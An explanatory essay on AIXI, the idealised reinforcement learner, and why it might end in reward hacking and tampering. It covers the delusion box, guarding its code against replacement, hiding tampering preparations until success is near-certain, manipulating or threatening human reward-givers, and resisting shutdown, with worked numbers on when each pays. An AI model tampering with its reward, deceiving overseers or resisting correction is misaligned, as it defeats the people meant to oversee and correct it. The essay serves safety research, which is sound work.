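# Why AIXI-style reinforcement learning may end in reward hacking instead of cooperation with humans

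## What AIXI is and what cooperation would mean for it

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts on its surroundings, receives a number called a reward after each action, and learns to collect more reward over time. Most such programs work in one narrow setting, such as a board game. AIXI, by contrast, starts by assuming only that some computer program could generate its surroundings, and it takes whichever action it expects to bring the most reward in the long run. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced the model in a March 2000 report, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) explains it more gently.

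People use rewards to tell an agent what they want, but AIXI maximises the rewards themselves. Because it can learn any computable environment, it can also learn where its rewards come from, and a number of researchers have concluded that it would eventually seize control of their source. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* states that AIXI cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks because of its "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking". Whether this conclusion follows depends on details of how AIXI is defined.

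### Actions, percepts and value

At each time step, the agent sends out an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image or a line of text) and a reward, here a number between 0 and 1. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that takes a history and gives the next action, or probabilities over actions. An environment takes a history plus the latest action and gives probabilities for the next percept. These definitions follow *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026).

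AIXI assumes very little about its environment. Textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes that the rules of the world stay fixed, or that the agent can recover from any mistake. AIXI needs neither assumption, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*. Its environment may contain people, provided that a computer could in principle simulate them.

Since rewards keep coming, the agent needs a way to compare one stream of them with another. Kim and Lee use a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, and define the return at time t as

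R = (1 − γ) × (r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …)

The factor (1 − γ) keeps the total between 0 and 1, so a constant reward of 1 per step gives a return of 1. The value of a policy in an environment is its expected return, given the history so far. Discounting also determines how far ahead the agent effectively looks. With γ = 0.9, all rewards beyond the next 44 steps together carry at most 1% of the total weight. That horizon grows to 459 steps with γ = 0.99 and about 4,600 with γ = 0.999. Genewein and colleagues note that tasks without an end have no unique best trade-off between near and distant rewards, so the designer has to choose γ.

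### Weighing every computable environment

If AIXI knew its environment, finding the best policy would be a matter of calculation, however long. It does not know, and so it keeps a weight on every computable environment at once. At the start the weight of an environment ν is

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces ν. Each extra bit halves the weight, and an environment whose description runs ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth as much. This is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 for the problem of predicting sequences. It turns Occam's razor into a number: simple explanations get more credit in advance, but no computable explanation gets zero.

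The agent's prediction for the next percept is the weighted average of what all these environments predict, and the usual symbol for that mixture is ξ. After each percept e the weights change by Bayes' rule, which Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, write as a one-line update:

new w(ν) = old w(ν) × ν(e) / ξ(e)

An environment gains weight when it gave the percept a higher probability than the average did.

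Suppose that only two environments were possible, A with a 10-bit description and B with a 12-bit one. (Real descriptions would be far longer, but only the difference matters.) A's weight is four times B's, so after scaling the weights to add up to 1, A has 0.80 and B has 0.20. The agent has two buttons. The right one always gives a reward of 0.6 in both environments. The left one gives either 1 or 0, with a 0.5 chance of 1 in A and a 0.9 chance in B. Under the mixture, a left press therefore has a 0.80 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.58 chance of giving 1. The agent presses left and receives 1. The weight of A falls to 0.80 × 0.5 / 0.58 = 0.69, and B's rises to 0.31. If the next two left presses also give 1, B's weight overtakes A's.

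| Left presses, all paid | Weight of A | Weight of B | Predicted chance that the next left press pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

AIXI's rule for acting is to choose the action with the highest value under the mixture, on the assumption that it will go on choosing in the same way afterwards. For each possible action it considers each percept that might follow, weighs that percept by its probability under ξ, adds the reward in the percept to the discounted value of the best continuation, and takes the action with the largest total:

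value of action a = Σ over percepts e of ξ(e) × [(1 − γ)·r + γ × (best value available after a and e)]

The continuation includes the updated weights, so AIXI explores without being separately instructed to. In the button example, an agent that maximized only the next reward would press right, since its expected reward is 0.60 and the left button's is 0.58. With γ = 0.99, it is better to start with the left button. One simple plan is to press left ten times, stay with it if at least eight presses gave a reward, and otherwise switch to the right button for good. Under the starting weights, that plan has a value of about 0.64, against 0.60 for pressing right forever. The first few presses have a slightly lower expected reward, but they may reveal that the left button is much better. Once the weights are lopsided enough, the expected benefit of another test no longer makes up for the reward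 lost by testing, and AIXI stops exploring.

AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other policy has a higher expected value averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. In any single environment, another agent may do better.

### Reward as part of the percept

Hutter models the agent and environment as two machines joined by two tapes. The agent writes its action on one, and the environment reads it and writes the percept on the other. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) likewise describes the environment's program as writing both the observation and the reward on its output tape. AIXI gets the reward as a number with each observation, but it is never given a description of the task or a list of the states of the world that its designers would like to see.

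The mechanism that produces the reward is therefore part of the environment, and AIXI has to learn it like everything else. Each program that generates a candidate environment must also generate the rewards, so every hypothesis about the world includes one about where reward comes from. *The AIXI perspective on AI safety* makes this point and adds that people have no special standing among AIXI's hypotheses. They are whatever pattern in the program's output corresponds to people, and nothing in that output marks their wishes as important.

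Hutter wrote that eventually "we (humans) will be the environment" and will use the reward to dictate what is good and what is wrong. That intention appears nowhere in the equations. Reinforcement learning as a whole has the same gap. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, which holds that all goals and purposes come down to maximising the expected sum of a "received scalar signal". If a supervisor watches a robot and types in a score, the formula uses the score the robot receives, regardless of what the supervisor saw.

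### Hacking, tampering and cooperation

Suppose designers want a clean floor, and a household robot gets more reward the less dirt a camera and its image software detect. The robot might sweep the dirt under a rug. This is reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend. The camera correctly measures the visible dirt, but the designers failed to reward the right thing. The robot might also hold a photograph of a clean floor in front of the lens, or break into the computer that stores the score. These are examples of reward tampering, also called wireheading, which is reward hacking by interfering with the reward channel, the whole physical and computational path by which reward reaches the agent.

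When a person supplies the reward, that person is part of the path by which it reaches the agent. Hutter wrote in 2003 that sufficiently intelligent agents may increase their rewards by psychologically manipulating or threatening their human teachers. He regarded this as a general problem with any intelligence above the human level. Both tactics count as tampering in this report.

He was less worried that AIXI would tamper with the reward signal directly. Where no manipulable humans supply the reward, he thought AIXI might hack into its own feedback but would probably resist, much as most people avoid hard drugs because of the later effects. The analogy holds only if tampering shortens the agent's life or reduces its later reward. AIXI's definition doesn't penalize tampering itself, so an agent that could tamper and then keep the arrangement safe would not have this reason to hold back.

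In his master's thesis, *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) built a simplified relative of AIXI that moves around a grid looking for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile alters the agent so that every later percept brings the maximum reward. The agent searches normally until this second tile is within the six steps it can plan ahead, then heads straight for it and does nothing useful afterwards. The experiment confirms that the decision rule does not stop the agent from hacking its reward once its model includes the option. It is not evidence that real agents would find such an option, because Aslanides built it into the grid.

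From here on, an agent is "cooperative" or "human-compatible" if it pursues what people use the reward to indicate and leaves them able to correct it. A robot that keeps the floor spotless but has disabled its off switch fails the second condition, and one that accepts every correction but hides the dirt again each time fails the first. Openness to correction, which safety researchers call corrigibility, matters because designers will get the reward wrong at first and need the chance to fix it. AIXI Labs is a safety research organisation that launched in July 2026 to study agents of this kind. Its central problem is closely related to corrigibility. It asks how to teach an agent to act competently on people's behalf without the agent corrupting the teaching while it is being taught.

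AIXI's definition allows cooperation. AIXI will do honest work as long as that is the best available way to get reward, and it will accept correction if resisting would reduce its reward. But it does these things because they lead to reward, and an observer who sees only good behaviour cannot tell what the agent would do if something else led to more reward.

### What "converge" can mean

Theorems about AIXI often say that something converges, and much confusion about its safety comes from running together three different claims.

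If the true environment is computable, the forecasts of AIXI's mixture approach the true probabilities as the history grows. Solomonoff proved this for passive sequence prediction, and Hutter extended it to agents, but only for the actions the agent takes. The forecasts may stay badly wrong about actions it never tries.

Acting optimally is a stronger requirement than predicting accurately. In Hutter's example, the first action leads either to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, or to "hell", where every later reward is 0, and the agent has no way to know beforehand which action leads where. An agent that chooses wrongly soon predicts its rewards perfectly but can't raise them above 0. Kim and Lee use a more lenient standard, strong asymptotic optimality, which compares the agent at each moment with the best policy available from that moment on. Even the agent in hell meets this standard,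 because no available policy would earn it more reward. Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that AIXI can fail this standard too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that a badly chosen prior can keep AIXI on a poor policy forever.

The remaining claim, that the agent's behaviour settles on what humans intended, does not follow from either of the others. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) warn in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that even a policy that is optimal in the true environment might be catastrophically misaligned, because it maximises the formally specified value at the expense of the designers' purpose. If the highest-value policy in the real world is to take over the reward channel, better prediction and exploration bring the agent closer to doing so, while an agent that learns badly might never discover that it could.

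### Two kinds of access

"Access" is ambiguous in a similar way. It can mean the agent's access to its own reward channel, which depends on whether the environment allows some sequence of actions that would change the rewards without changing what the designers meant to reward. In Hutter's construction, the agent and the environment are separate machines that cannot change each other's working memory, so AIXI cannot rewrite a reward after reading it. Everything before that point, from the supervisor's judgement to the last wire that carries the reward, is part of the environment, and AIXI may be able to change it.

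It can also refer to how much of the agent's internal workings the designers can read or change. *The AIXI perspective on AI safety* calls this the access level and observes that each approach to AI safety tends to assume a particular level without stating it. Some researchers only set incentives from outside, while others study the detailed structure of a network as it trains.

Full access to AIXI's machinery would help its designers less than they might expect. AIXI's beliefs are weights on programs, and by Rice's theorem, no general procedure can determine from a program's text what the program will do in any interesting respect. Designers could look at every weight and still have no reliable way to pick out the programs in which, for example, reward depends on a clean floor. They could, however, use the probabilities that the mixture assigns to future percepts and the plans built on those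 probabilities.

The two kinds of access vary independently. A laboratory might see every prediction its agent makes and still leave the reward computer on the same network as the agent. Another might secure the reward channel well even though nobody understands the agent.

### A model nobody can run

No computer can implement AIXI, because its weights depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is generally not even computable in the limit, contrary to Hutter's original description. This means that no algorithm can produce a series of guesses that is sure to settle on AIXI's choice. They also showed that a version that only has to come within a small margin ε of the best value is computable in the limit. Hutter's computable alternative, AIXItl, considers only programs up to length l that run for at most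 time t per step. Its computation time grows in proportion to t × 2^l, which makes it far too slow for anything beyond toy problems.

Researchers still study AIXI, partly because it marks an upper limit. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which constrains every engine but doesn't provide a design for one. AIXI appeals to safety researchers because it pursues only an explicit reward, in environments rich enough to contain its own supervisors. They can therefore state arguments about reward tampering mathematically and try to prove them.

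It is unclear how far such theorems apply to working systems. Ebtekar and Cohen treat AIXI as an idealisation of large neural networks' preference for simple explanations. AIXI Labs goes further and expects agents that learn continually over long horizons to become more like AIXI as they grow more powerful, though its founders concede that they have yet to state this claim rigorously. One reader of their announcement objected that practitioners use reward to signal what they want, and that the formalism leaves this out. The reader saw little reason to expect systems trained with rewards that must convey what people want to end up like an agent without that requirement.

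## How controlling the reward channel comes out ahead

Once AIXI has found a way to tamper with its reward channel, it will do so if it expects more reward from tampering than from doing its assigned task. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied this choice by giving AIXI-like agents a device that can rewrite anything they are about to perceive.

### The delusion box

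The delusion box model divides the environment into two parts. The inner environment is the world the designers care about. The delusion box sits between that world and the agent, and every percept passes through it. The agent writes the box's program, which takes in the real percept and outputs the one the agent receives. Each action therefore consists of a program for the box and an ordinary action, such as moving an arm, for the inner environment. At the start, the box passes every percept on unchanged.

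The agent does not know in advance that part of each action goes to a box. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to become as confident of this as their argument requires, and they leave aside how it would reach that confidence from its rewards. All their agents plan the way AIXI does, but they differ in what they count as success and how they weigh the future.

The reward-seeking agent adds up its rewards over a fixed number of coming steps. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step, whatever happens outside. Suppose it gives the box's existence a probability P, and that honest work in a world with a box brings an average reward of r per step. Using the box is worth at least P × 1, even if the attempt earns nothing in a world without one. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, where the last term generously assumes that a world without a box would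 pay the maximum. So the agent uses the box, at the latest, when

P > 1 / (2 − r)

If honest work earns a reward of 0.5 per step, the agent uses the box once it is 67% sure that the box exists. At 0.8, it has to be 83% sure. A higher reward for honest work raises this threshold, but some level of confidence is always enough unless honest work earns the maximum reward.

The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal. It tries to reach a goal once, and each step of delay halves the value of success. It can still use the box to succeed, because Ring and Orseau define the goal in terms of what the agent observes. Suppose four observations in a row would count as reaching the goal, and achieving it in the real world takes ten steps. Having the box produce the four observations is worth 2^(−4) if the box exists, while doing the work is worth 2^(−10). The agent therefore uses the box once it assigns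 a probability above 1/64 to the box's existence.

The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next input. It makes many errors while learning to predict a complicated world, roughly one for each bit of the world's shortest description if it starts from the universal prior. It makes fewer while learning only that there is a box. Once it puts more than half of its weight on worlds with a box, it can make the box print zeros forever and predict every input correctly.

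Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constantly using the box. It aims to rule out as many possible worlds as it can by some future date. Since it wrote the box's program, it learns nothing new from the output, which any world containing a box could have produced. However long it watches that output, the total weight of the worlds it hasn't ruled out can never fall below the weight of all worlds with a box, so it has to let real observations through to reduce the total further.

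Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for a general AI. But in later experiments in a grid world with a source of random noise, Aslanides found that two knowledge-seeking agents that look for unpredictable inputs got stuck on the noise and stopped exploring. A version that values only what it learns about the environment explored normally. Even that version is not cooperative in the sense used here, because it pursues knowledge for its own sake and people have no way to tell it what they want.

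### Why a reward-seeker guards its own code

The agents so far risk nothing by using the box, since nothing can harm them. Ring and Orseau then put the agent's code inside the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it, though an infinitely fast computer outside that environment still runs the code. They also introduce a survival agent, which scores 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

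Their main argument concerns a simple case in which the reward-seeker's code either stays as it is or turns into a "simpleton", a program that takes the same action forever and makes the box show a reward of 0. The reward-seeker does best by setting the box to show 1. From then on, its reward is 1 as long as its code is intact and 0 once the simpleton has replaced it. The survival agent assigns reward in the same way, so the two agents behave identically. Events in the world now matter to the reward-seeker only if they threaten its code.

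The reinforcement-learning agent can also use the delusion box to change its reward while leaving the rest of the percept alone, so it still sees what is going on and can plan against threats. Hutter's comparison between reward hacking and hard drugs fits badly here because, as Ring and Orseau point out, their agent can still reason as well as before, unlike a human drug user. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their observations to benefit from the box, which stops them from seeing danger. A goal-seeker might therefore look for a safe state first, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and switch on the box afterwards.

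Ring and Orseau present all of this as "statements" and "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. The survival result holds for an agent that already knows its environment and whose code can take only two forms. They consider it reasonable to expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way, but do not prove it.

### Delay and the risk of failure

The delusion box works at once and costs nothing. Real tampering would probably take preparation, and it might fail.

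Suppose honest work gives the agent a reward of 0.8 per step forever. To tamper with the reward channel, the agent has to stop working for ten steps, during which it receives 0. If the attempt succeeds, it receives 1 at every later step. If the attempt fails, people cut off its reward and it receives 0 from then on.

Honest work has a value of 0.8. Successful tampering has a value of γ^10, because the first ten rewards are missing from the discounted sum. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, this is 0.904. An attempt that succeeds with probability p is then worth 0.904 × p, which exceeds 0.8 if p is above about 88%. If γ is 0.9, successful tampering is worth only 0.349, so the agent would keep working honestly even if tampering were certain to succeed.

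| Discount factor | Value of successful tampering | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.349 | Never pays |
| 0.98 | 0.817 | 98% |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 88% |
| 0.999 | 0.990 | 81% |

The agents in the table all have the same goal. The one with a discount factor of 0.9 does honest work only because ten steps without reward outweigh what it would gain by tampering. If it found a way to tamper in two steps, success would be worth 0.81, and it would try if it were almost certain to succeed.

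The penalty for failed tampering also matters. With a discount factor of 0.99, designers who could foil one attempt in eight and then stop all reward would make tampering not worthwhile, provided the agent knew this. If they instead undid the damage and put the agent back to work at a reward of 0.8 per step, the chance of success needed to justify tampering would drop from 88% to about 42%. The agent's good behaviour depends on how far ahead it looks and what opportunities it has, and either can change while its objective stays the same.

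### Tampering in a grid world

Aslanides's agent is a crude example of the effect of horizon, because it went for the reward-rewriting tile only once the tile was within planning range. The tile gave a reward of about 10^16 per step, the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely, so it was clearly the better choice once the agent could plan that far ahead.

In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) used the same software, AIXIjs, to study what happens as an agent becomes able to change more of its own machinery. They call an agent partially embedded if its actions can change some part of the process that turns the world into percepts, beliefs and rewards. They drew causal diagrams of such agents and found six places where tampering could occur.

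| What the agent can alter | What tampering achieves | Tried in AIXIjs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | The maximum reward arrives at every step | Yes |
| Reward function | Every state of the world earns the maximum | Yes |
| Observation signal | The agent always observes whatever pays best | Yes |
| Observation function | Every state of the world looks like the best-paying one | Yes |
| Stored belief | The agent's memory holds whichever belief pays best | No |
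| Rule for updating beliefs | Any observation counts as evidence for that belief | No |

An agent has a reason to use one of these routes only if doing so increases its reward. If reward depended directly on the state of the world, corrupting the camera would gain the agent nothing. In practice, a reward function has to work from observations, so corrupting the camera can increase reward. For example, a cleaning robot that loses reward whenever it sees dirt can avoid the loss by covering its camera.

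Designers might instead reward the robot for believing the floor is clean, since closing its eyes would not convince it that the dirt had gone. But that belief is stored in memory, and a robot able to edit that memory could make itself believe the floor is clean. Majha and colleagues were unsure whether an agent that updates its beliefs strictly by Bayes' rule would have any reason to do this. They found more generally that each redesign that closes one route to reward hacking may open others, as long as the agent can access the parts the redesign adds.

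The experiments covered the first four routes, in grids from 7 × 7 to 20 × 20 tiles, each with a special tile that carried out the tampering. Agents with limited computing power sometimes missed the opportunity, but they took it consistently when they planned far enough ahead. The results confirm that agents following the same decision rule exploit quite different parts of the machinery. They do not test the trade-off between delay, risk and honestly earned reward, because tampering could not fail and the agents knew the whole layout from the start except where the reward dispenser was.

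### From tampering to self-preservation

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares a reward-seeking AI to a bear trained with fish. A cub does tricks to get fish, but a grown grizzly can take the fish out of the trainer's hands and has no further reason to do tricks.

If an AI took its reward in this way, its operators might notice and switch it off or undo the change. Since the AI maximises reward over the whole future, its best plan includes preventing that and securing the electricity and spare parts its computer will need. Bengio and colleagues add that it would have to wait until it had a workable plan for taking control, and hide its intentions in the meantime. On their account, the prospect of tampering later therefore gives the AI a motive to preserve itself and deceive people before any tampering takes place.

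An agent that can hide its preparations has more reason to tamper. In the worked example, the agent gave up ten steps of reward to prepare. Suppose instead that it can prepare in secret and keep earning 0.8 a step. Both plans then bring the same reward for the first ten steps, so only the later rewards matter. After that, the agent gets 0.8 a step for certain if it doesn't tamper, or has a probability p of getting 1 a step if it does. Tampering therefore has the higher expected reward whenever p is above 80%, whatever the discount factor, so even the agent with a discount factor of 0.9, which would never tamper if it had to prepare openly, now does.

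Patience can make an agent behave well for longer. Suppose an agent has a discount factor of 0.99 and an 85% chance of tampering successfully today. It would gain from tampering at once, since 0.85 is more than the 0.8 it expects per step from honest work. But if ten more steps of honest work would raise its chance to 99%, waiting is worth about 0.97, so it does better to wait. During those ten steps, its behaviour would look the same as that of an agent with no plan to tamper.

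Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that common arguments that AI agents will resist shutdown need more premises than their proponents supply. Survival may serve one of an agent's goals, but the agent may have others, such as respect for human preferences, that count against resisting. To predict what it will do, we have to know all its goals and how it weighs them. Thorstad allows that the arguments would succeed for agents that place no value on human welfare for its own sake, but that is a strong assumption.

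For AIXI, the assumption is true by definition, because reward is its only goal and human welfare matters only so far as it affects reward. Thorstad's objection is much stronger against extending the argument from AIXI to other AI systems, whose goals nobody has written down in an equation.

Thorstad also examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can protect its shutdown button, leave it alone or press it. The agent will reliably protect the button if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press it if it prefers what it expects after a press. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent cares about the results and not about whether it interfered with the button. Thorstad notes that some natural replies to the theorem involve rejecting this assumption. AIXI satisfies it, however, because two histories with the same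 rewards have the same value no matter what the agent did to get them.

What the theorem implies for AIXI depends on the range of possible rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and AIXI expects shutdown to bring 0 forever, it will keep the shutdown button from being pressed whenever it can do so without losing reward. If all rewards lay between −1 and 0 and it still expected shutdown to bring 0, it would press the button itself. Both cases assume that AIXI can form an expectation about being shut down, which many of its critics doubt.

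### An agent that stands outside the world

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents like AIXI "dualistic" because they exist outside their environment and interact with it only in fixed ways. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI, as others have, to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating the player. Likewise, none of AIXI's hypotheses contains a computer that runs AIXI. This might suggest that AIXI could never understand or take control of its own reward channel. Majha and colleagues define AIXI as an agent that cannot influence its reward signal, and expect tampering only from working approximations.

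This conclusion depends on where the boundary between agent and environment lies. In Hutter's construction, the reward channel is part of the environment, so AIXI can learn about it as it learns about anything else. This requires no self-knowledge, just as a video-game player can discover a bug that fills the score counter without thinking they are inside the game. The same is true of the delusion box, because to the agent, a world with a box is an ordinary environment in which some actions change what it perceives.

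Critics of AIXI's dualism tend to agree that AIXI would do better by controlling its reward channel. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch warns that the separation of mind and matter may make it hard for AIXI to predict the effects of its actions. He still expects that a sufficiently smart AIXI whose reward comes from a man pressing a button would see that it could threaten him, deceive him or have someone else take his place. Rob B makes a much harsher case in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between a critic and an imaginary defender of AIXI. The critic argues that AIXI cannot conceive of its own death and might drop an anvil on its hardware to see what happens. But the critic still expects AIXI to work out, given enough time, that its best policy is to seize the reward button and "neutralize" anyone who might stop it.

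Dualism causes more trouble for the survival motive. AIXI always predicts that its future actions will come from the same rule applied to an intact memory, so it has no hypothesis in which damage to its computer changes how it thinks. It can consider environments that give zero reward forever after some event, such as a falling anvil. But it has never experienced a permanent shutdown, so it would have to base its expectations about one on milder events.

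In the dialogue, the defender proposes to teach AIXI caution by lowering its reward as it approaches danger. The critic replies that AIXI would notice the punishments come from people and would test whether the punishments stop when nobody is there. Ring and Orseau's survival result doesn't settle this disagreement, because they changed the model to place the agent's code in the world and let the agent observe it.

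AIXI could resist correction even if it had no concept of death. People who discover the tampering might restore the original reward, and AIXI can learn to predict and prevent a fall in reward as it would any other ordinary event. It therefore has a more reliable motive to guard the reward channel than to guard its own hardware. An AIXI that failed to recognize threats to its hardware might destroy itself by accident, which would end the tampering without making it cooperative.

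Any machine that approximates AIXI would have to run on hardware inside the world, and it is uncertain how much of AIXI's inability to model itself as part of that world it would inherit. Wyeth and Hutter studied one direct repair, joint AIXI, which treats its own actions as produced by the same rules as its percepts. Researchers had generally assumed, without proof, that this agent fails. Wyeth and Hutter proved that its predictions can go wrong even in an environment that only repeats each action back as the percept, if an adversary picks the actions. With a standard rescaling of its probabilities, it does learn to predict any deterministic environment. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever produce the sequences that mislead it when choosing its own actions.

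## Why reward data cannot separate the goal from the signal

Ring and Orseau assumed that their agents had somehow become confident that the delusion box existed. An agent that has only earned its reward honestly has never seen tampering work, so it needs some other reason to suspect that it would. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that honestly earned rewards also fit the explanation that reward comes from the signal itself, and that a capable agent will have an incentive to find out whether this explanation is right.

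### The box and the camera

Their example avoids the usual difficulty of deciding what to measure. A magic box displays an always accurate number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. The designers point a camera at the display, and a program reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent isn't given a model of how the world works, so it has to learn how its actions affect that reward.

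The agent can form at least two hypotheses about where its reward comes from. The intended hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, and the signal hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera sees. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen calls these the "distal" and "proximal" models, because the box is far from the agent's computation and the camera is near it. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the two numbers are the same, and both hypotheses predict every reward correctly.

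Bayes' rule therefore cannot choose between them. Dividing the update for one hypothesis by the update for the other gives

new w(signal) / new w(intended) = old w(signal) / old w(intended) × signal(e) / intended(e)

where the last fraction compares the probabilities that the two hypotheses gave to the latest percept e. When those probabilities are equal, the fraction is 1 and the ratio stays where it was. An agent that starts out considering the intended hypothesis nine times as likely as the signal hypothesis will still do so after a million rewards. Both hypotheses may gain weight as others fail, but the ratio between them comes entirely from the prior.

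Cohen says in the interview that we can't just tell the agent to make the world better, because nobody knows how to turn that instruction into a program that picks actions accordingly. Information about the goal has to reach the agent by some physical route, and any such route makes a signal hypothesis possible. This would still be true if economic statistics sent over the internet replaced the box.

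There are also many signal hypotheses. Reward might equal the number sent down a particular wire, or the one that ends up in a particular memory cell. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes a version in which reward is either what a human operator gives or what the computer has stored. Both are accurate if nobody has ever tampered with the memory.

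One of the podcast's hosts suggested separating the goal from the signal during training by holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times and telling the agent that this doesn't count. Cohen replied that the message also has to reach the agent through something, such as a button. The new data then fit a slightly more complicated signal hypothesis, that reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Cohen thought that adding enough such complications might eventually lead an agent to disregard the signal hypothesis, and he hoped that others would look into this.

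The agent can, however, refute the intended hypothesis. If a card marked 1 covers a box that shows 0.6, the camera records 1 and the agent receives 1. No arrangement of cards can refute the signal hypothesis, because everything that reaches the agent comes through the camera. More generally, Cohen and colleagues write that the agent may conclude that what satisfied people "was the sending of the reward itself; no observation can refute that". The signal hypothesis correctly predicts what the agent will receive, so the designers already know how a test would turn out, but they don't know whether the agent will run one.

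### When a test is worth its cost

Suppose the agent gives the signal hypothesis a probability of 10% and the intended hypothesis 90%. Honest work brings a reward of 0.8 per step under either hypothesis. To test them, the agent spends one step holding a card marked 1 in front of the camera. It receives 1 if the signal hypothesis is true, and we assume it receives 0 if the intended hypothesis is true. (This overstates the loss, since the world would still have some value while the agent held up the card.) Afterwards it can take the card down and go back to work, with no lasting effects from the test.

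The expected reward during the test is 0.1, so the agent gives up 0.7 for one step. A single step has a weight of 1 − γ in the agent's value, so with a discount factor γ of 0.99 the loss is 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007. The 10% chance of discovering that it can get 1 per step from then on instead of 0.8 adds 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.020, so the agent runs the test. With γ at 0.9, the loss rises to 0.07 and the gain falls to 0.018, so it keeps working.

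In this example, testing pays whenever

p / (1 − p) > 4 × (1 − γ)

where p is the probability of the signal hypothesis. The factor of 4 is the reward for honest work, 0.8, divided by the 0.2 by which it falls short of the maximum.

| Discount factor | Cost of the test at p = 10% | Expected gain at p = 10% | Testing pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.070 | 0.018 | 29% |
| 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.020 | 3.8% |
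| 0.999 | 0.0007 | 0.020 | 0.4% |

A patient agent will therefore test even a signal hypothesis that it considers very unlikely. AIXI's ordinary planning includes such tests because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, AIXI starts out highly uncertain about both the reward function and how the world works.

The numbers depend heavily on the agent being able to go back to work at once. If the operators withheld reward for two more steps after any test, whatever its result, the agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would no longer find the test worthwhile. An agent with a discount factor of 0.999 would still find it worthwhile with up to 23 such steps.

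If the card works, the agent's beliefs change quickly. The agent rules out the intended hypothesis if that hypothesis gave a reward of 1 zero probability. If it instead allowed a 1% chance of a freak reading, one successful test would raise the probability of the signal hypothesis from 10% to 92%, and a second would raise it to 99.9%. The agent still cannot tell whether reward depends on the camera, the wire or the memory cell, because the card changes all three together, but it has little reason to find out while the card brings the maximum reward.

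A human in the agent's place might conclude that the reading was fake and that the box was still what mattered, but AIXI counts a fake reward the same as any other.

In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen considers an agent that stops seeing its rewards and knows it. No future observation can then favour either hypothesis, so the agent maximises the average of the rewards under the two hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. In the box example, it would put a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera and guard it, while also working to raise the number on the box. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, neither aim can overwhelm the other, and a sufficiently capable agent might almost fully achieve both. The world would then be much better for people, although the agent would devote vast resources to guarding the paper. However,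 such an agent can no longer refine its understanding of what people want.

### What the argument assumes

Cohen sets out six assumptions. The first four lead to the test, and the other two lead from a successful test to a loss of human control.

| Assumption | What follows if it fails |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings, including where reward comes from, at least as well as a person does | The signal hypothesis may never occur to it |
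| It weighs the benefits of learning against the costs and acts accordingly | It may leave the signal hypothesis untested even when a test would pay |
| It has no strong initial bias against the signal hypothesis | It takes the intended hypothesis for granted and pursues that |
| A cheap test exists | It goes on with honest work, or pursues both hypotheses at once |
| If theory can't rule out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | It may learn that tampering pays but have no way to make the arrangement last |
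| An advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one wherever winning is possible | People may be able to stop it |

AIXI satisfies the first two by definition, since it considers every computable hypothesis and plans optimally under its own uncertainty. The third depends on its prior, and the others depend mainly on its surroundings.

For agents other than AIXI, even the first assumption is controversial. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a simple agent may merely associate high reward with the actions people want, while one with a better understanding of the world would see a deeper explanation. In his essay, Cohen responds to critics who doubt that advanced agents will try to maximise reward. He grants that a chess program could collect plenty of reward just by trying to win at chess. But he asks the critics to imagine an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50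 attempts at each. To do well, it has to use the early attempts to learn what earns points and the rest to earn them. Cohen thinks an agent that learned to do this in games would find the same approach useful elsewhere.
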